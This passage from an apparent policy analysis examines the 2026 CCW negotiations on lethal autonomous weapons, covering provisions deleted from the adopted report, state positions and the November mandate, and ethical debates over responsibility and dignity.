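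Human Rights Watch still reads the adopted report as affirming that both human control and human judgement are necessary. The text allows that reading but no longer requires it. A state could argue that software that keeps a drone inside a boundary provides the control, and that a commander exercised the judgement at launch. Whether that argument is sound depends on who set the boundary and how much they could foresee, so the disputed phrase makes records of those decisions more important.

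### What disappeared

Human Rights Watch and the magazine 한겨레21 together list most of the deletions. 한겨레21 compared the report with a later draft from June 2026, which contained some new provisions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent in December 2025, present in June 2026 | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Removed |
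| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Removed |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States had to refrain | Removed |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits that states should set | Removed |
| Modifications to existing weapons | States should review significant ones | Removed |
| Design and development | States had to take the rules into account | References removed |
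| Changes that a weapon makes to its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
| The law that human control must uphold | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Accounts conflict |

한겨레21 lists the clause on mission parameters as deleted. But on the evening of the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised. The statement would make little sense unless some version of the clause was still in the text.

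Human Rights Watch reports that the text now covers only humanitarian law. In den Bosch described the law it covers a week later as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law. The difference is worth checking against the wording of CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, because the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that human rights law also applies to these weapons. Human rights law would matter most for something like a sentry gun on a border in peacetime, although the CCW deals mainly with armed conflict.

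### The arguments over the deletions

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as *explainability* and *traceability* were unclear. That was a reason to define the terms, and a representative of the University of Nottingham did so in reply. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An examiner could test traceability by giving investigators the log of a trial and asking them to work out what the weapon had detected and why it fired.

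Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan had the stronger argument, because a requirement can specify an error rate and the conditions in which it applies, as range trials already do.

In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report still requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. This requirement keeps part of the idea, but understanding a weapon before a strike is different from being able to reconstruct the strike afterwards. The Vincennes tapes settled whether the airliner was climbing only because the ship had recorded its height.

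The draft came closest to defining human control as the power to foresee and limit force in its ban on unforeseeable effects, which was deleted. Israel objected that humanitarian law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and doesn't make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States objected that the clause repeated another one, which already required states to use the weapons lawfully. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a clause that repeats existing law doesn't demand more than the law does.

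Austria thought the clause restated existing law, and complained that no delegation had questioned it for years. The clause did contain the words "as required by IHL", which answers most of Israel's concern. The American objection is stronger as a point of law, but a specific clause can be useful even if it is legally redundant. A reviewer reading this one knows to test whether users can predict a weapon's effects, which a general duty to obey the law doesn't specify.

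The clause on manufacture and transfer was dropped for a different reason. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, in den Bosch explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. He removed the paragraph and suggested that future negotiations could return to it. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this but were willing to continue.

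### What the ICRC and states want

The ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the elements in the draft and add two more in any binding instrument. The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The second would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

The evidence supports the restriction on objects fairly well, because their legal status seldom changes and most autonomous weapons already operate within it. However, the restriction would prevent a force from using such a weapon against, for example, a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. The ban on targeting people depends partly on evidence and partly on ethics. If sensors became better at recognising surrender, the practical case for the ban would weaken, but many of its supporters would still want to keep it.

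Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. This position is coherent and allows for the differences between a ship and a tank. But it would also let a state call almost any arrangement human control, and other states would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

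The United States likewise holds that existing law is enough. In September its delegation mainly wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and to make clear which sentences were not law. States belong to different treaties, so a sentence that restates one state's duty may create a new duty for another. That is a good reason to draft carefully but a weaker reason to oppose a treaty, because a state takes on a treaty's obligations only if it joins.

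Türkiye accepted the report conditionally. It stated that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and that they don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read every "must" in the text as referring to a state's existing duties. It also opposed treating the GGE's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Other states don't have to share this interpretation, but it shows that agreeing on a phrase may commit states to very little.

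Supporters of a treaty object to leaving the details to each state. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures come from campaigners and may not count exactly the same commitment, but support was clearly broad.

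Research could test both camps' claims. If armed forces subject to the same law apply very different limits to the same model of weapon, existing law is giving them little guidance, which would support Austria's position. If they have independently set similar limits, Russia's view becomes more credible. Researchers could start by completing coding sheets for one weapon in five or six navies.

### The mandate of November 2026

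The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what would follow. There were two plans for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven states wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

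States adopted neither plan in full. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that an all-night session ending on 21 November failed to overcome Russia's objections. States settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. JURIST attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The accounts are compatible if both governments opposed a treaty mandate and Russia held out longest.

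The GGE will continue its work in 2027 and has until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, states left the question of legal force to a recommendation by the GGE. Since the group works by consensus, a single state could prevent it from recommending a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result a "minimal consensus", which seems fair, since states agreed to write something but postponed deciding what it would be.

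The form of a rule matters more under such a mandate. A standard or recommended procedure can still influence training manuals and weapons purchases when it is part of a political declaration. A ban without legal force is weaker, because the states most likely to use the weapon can ignore it. Governments that want stronger rules can adopt them at home or negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but some of the main military powers stayed out of those treaties.

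### Does practice show what is acceptable?

Most evidence about fielded weapons shows what armed forces already do, and that practice can help shape international law. A rule of customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Türkiye evidently had this in mind when it stated that accepting the September report was not an admission that the report reflected settled customary law. Navies seldom issue a similar disclaimer about their use of the Phalanx.

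Bode is concerned about a less formal process, in which designers, trainers and crews settle on an amount of human involvement that seems adequate to them. Others copy it, and diplomats later cite it as normal, although nobody argued that it was enough.

Suppose crews have 30 seconds to judge a target, and reviewers approve each new weapon if it allows at least 80% of the time its predecessor did. No single approval looks reckless, but after five generations crews could have less than ten seconds. Reviewers could prevent this by requiring the crew of every new weapon to catch the same share of planted errors, whatever the previous weapon allowed.

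The reply to Bode is that constraints that work in service show what is feasible, which is in line with Horowitz and Scharre's objection to impractical definitions. Diplomats who know nothing about existing practice may well write a rule that no crew can follow and that therefore protects nobody.

Both arguments are sound, but they support different conclusions. If one force uses a limit successfully, others can't easily dismiss it as impossible. For example, users of the Super aEgis II chose to have a person approve each shot, which is good evidence that sentry guns can be used this way. But if no force uses a limit, it may be because nobody has tried. Wide use of a weapon shows only that forces find it useful. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for generations before most states agreed, in 1997, to ban them.

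Practice can therefore show that a rule is workable, but judging a weapon acceptable requires a separate argument about the people it may harm. It helps to record a finding, such as "crews can stop this gun in eight seconds", separately from a judgement, such as "eight seconds is enough". Whoever makes the judgement should have to defend it.

### Objections that evidence can answer

Some ethical objections to autonomous weapons are largely predictions, such as that the weapons will kill more civilians, that crews will defer to them, or that nobody will be able to switch them off. To identify such an objection, one can ask whether the critic would withdraw it if the weapon never struck a wrong target and always obeyed an abort command. If so, tests and records can support or weaken the objection, at least for a particular weapon in a particular place.

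Another common objection is that governments will go to war more readily if machines take the risks. This is also a factual claim, but testing it requires evidence about how governments decide to use force, which override logs and range trials don't provide.

### Responsibility

The objection about responsibility is partly factual. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon makes its own choices, it may be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not foresee those choices, or the commander, who did not control them. No one can meaningfully punish a machine either. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

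Researchers can determine whether this gap exists for a given weapon by applying Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition to the evidence. The gap is small for the CAPTOR mine but would be much wider for a swarm whose behaviour nobody had tested as a whole.

Evidence can also protect people from unfair blame. If an operator had two seconds to abort, and trained crews need at least nine seconds to recognise that kind of error, the operator was not in control, regardless of what is written in the manual. Responsibility then lies with whoever approved the arrangement or chose to use it there.

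But records cannot settle how much foresight makes someone blameworthy. Suppose a commander accepts a 20% chance of a wrong strike and follows every rule, and the weapon destroys a family's car, killing someone inside. The commander foresaw that something like this might happen, but not when, where or to whom. Some people would hold the commander fully responsible for the death because the commander chose to take the risk. Others would say that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch, but that the death was bad luck. The same question arises with artillery, but autonomous weapons make it more pressing because much more time can pass between the human decision and the death.

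A state can name in advance an officer who must answer for every strike. This guarantees that someone will face an inquiry, but it does not make that officer guilty. If the officer had no real influence over the weapon, the arrangement only provides someone to punish.

### Dignity

Critics who appeal to dignity object to the way a person dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, and that delegating the decision removes a chance for a human to deliberate. On this view, letting a weapon fire because someone matches a target profile means treating that person as a pattern of sensor readings, which wrongs them even if they are a lawful target and even if a human soldier would have made more mistakes.

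One objection to autonomous weapons is that they do not understand what a death means. Neither a flawless record nor better tracking would answer this objection, because a weapon could make no mistakes and hold fire whenever its designers' moral reasons required it to, and still lack that understanding.

The main reply is that a shell or a bomb doesn't understand either. On this view, it is enough that a person took the decision to use force seriously. Defenders of the objection can answer that a gunner at least decides to fire at that place at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of victim to a sensor. The disagreement depends largely on whether respect requires someone to consider each person individually or only the attack as a whole. Moral theories differ on this, and measurements of the weapon can't settle the question.

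Evidence can still show which weapons the objection applies to. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile kills nobody, so it hardly raises the objection, but the same gun does raise it when it fires at a small boat. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people, which the ICRC proposes to ban.

Evidence can also show that human approval doesn't always respect the dignity of the person targeted. If respect requires that someone consider the individual, the hasty checks reported for Lavender fail as badly as a sensor does. Critics who take dignity seriously would then have to oppose some strikes that a person approved, as well as those a machine carried out alone.

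Ethical arguments can still have a place in the law even though "ethical considerations" were removed from the September report. Under the CCW's preamble, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. States disagree about whether those words alone can prohibit a weapon. If they can, a court would have to decide what humanity requires, and error rates would be only part of what it considered.
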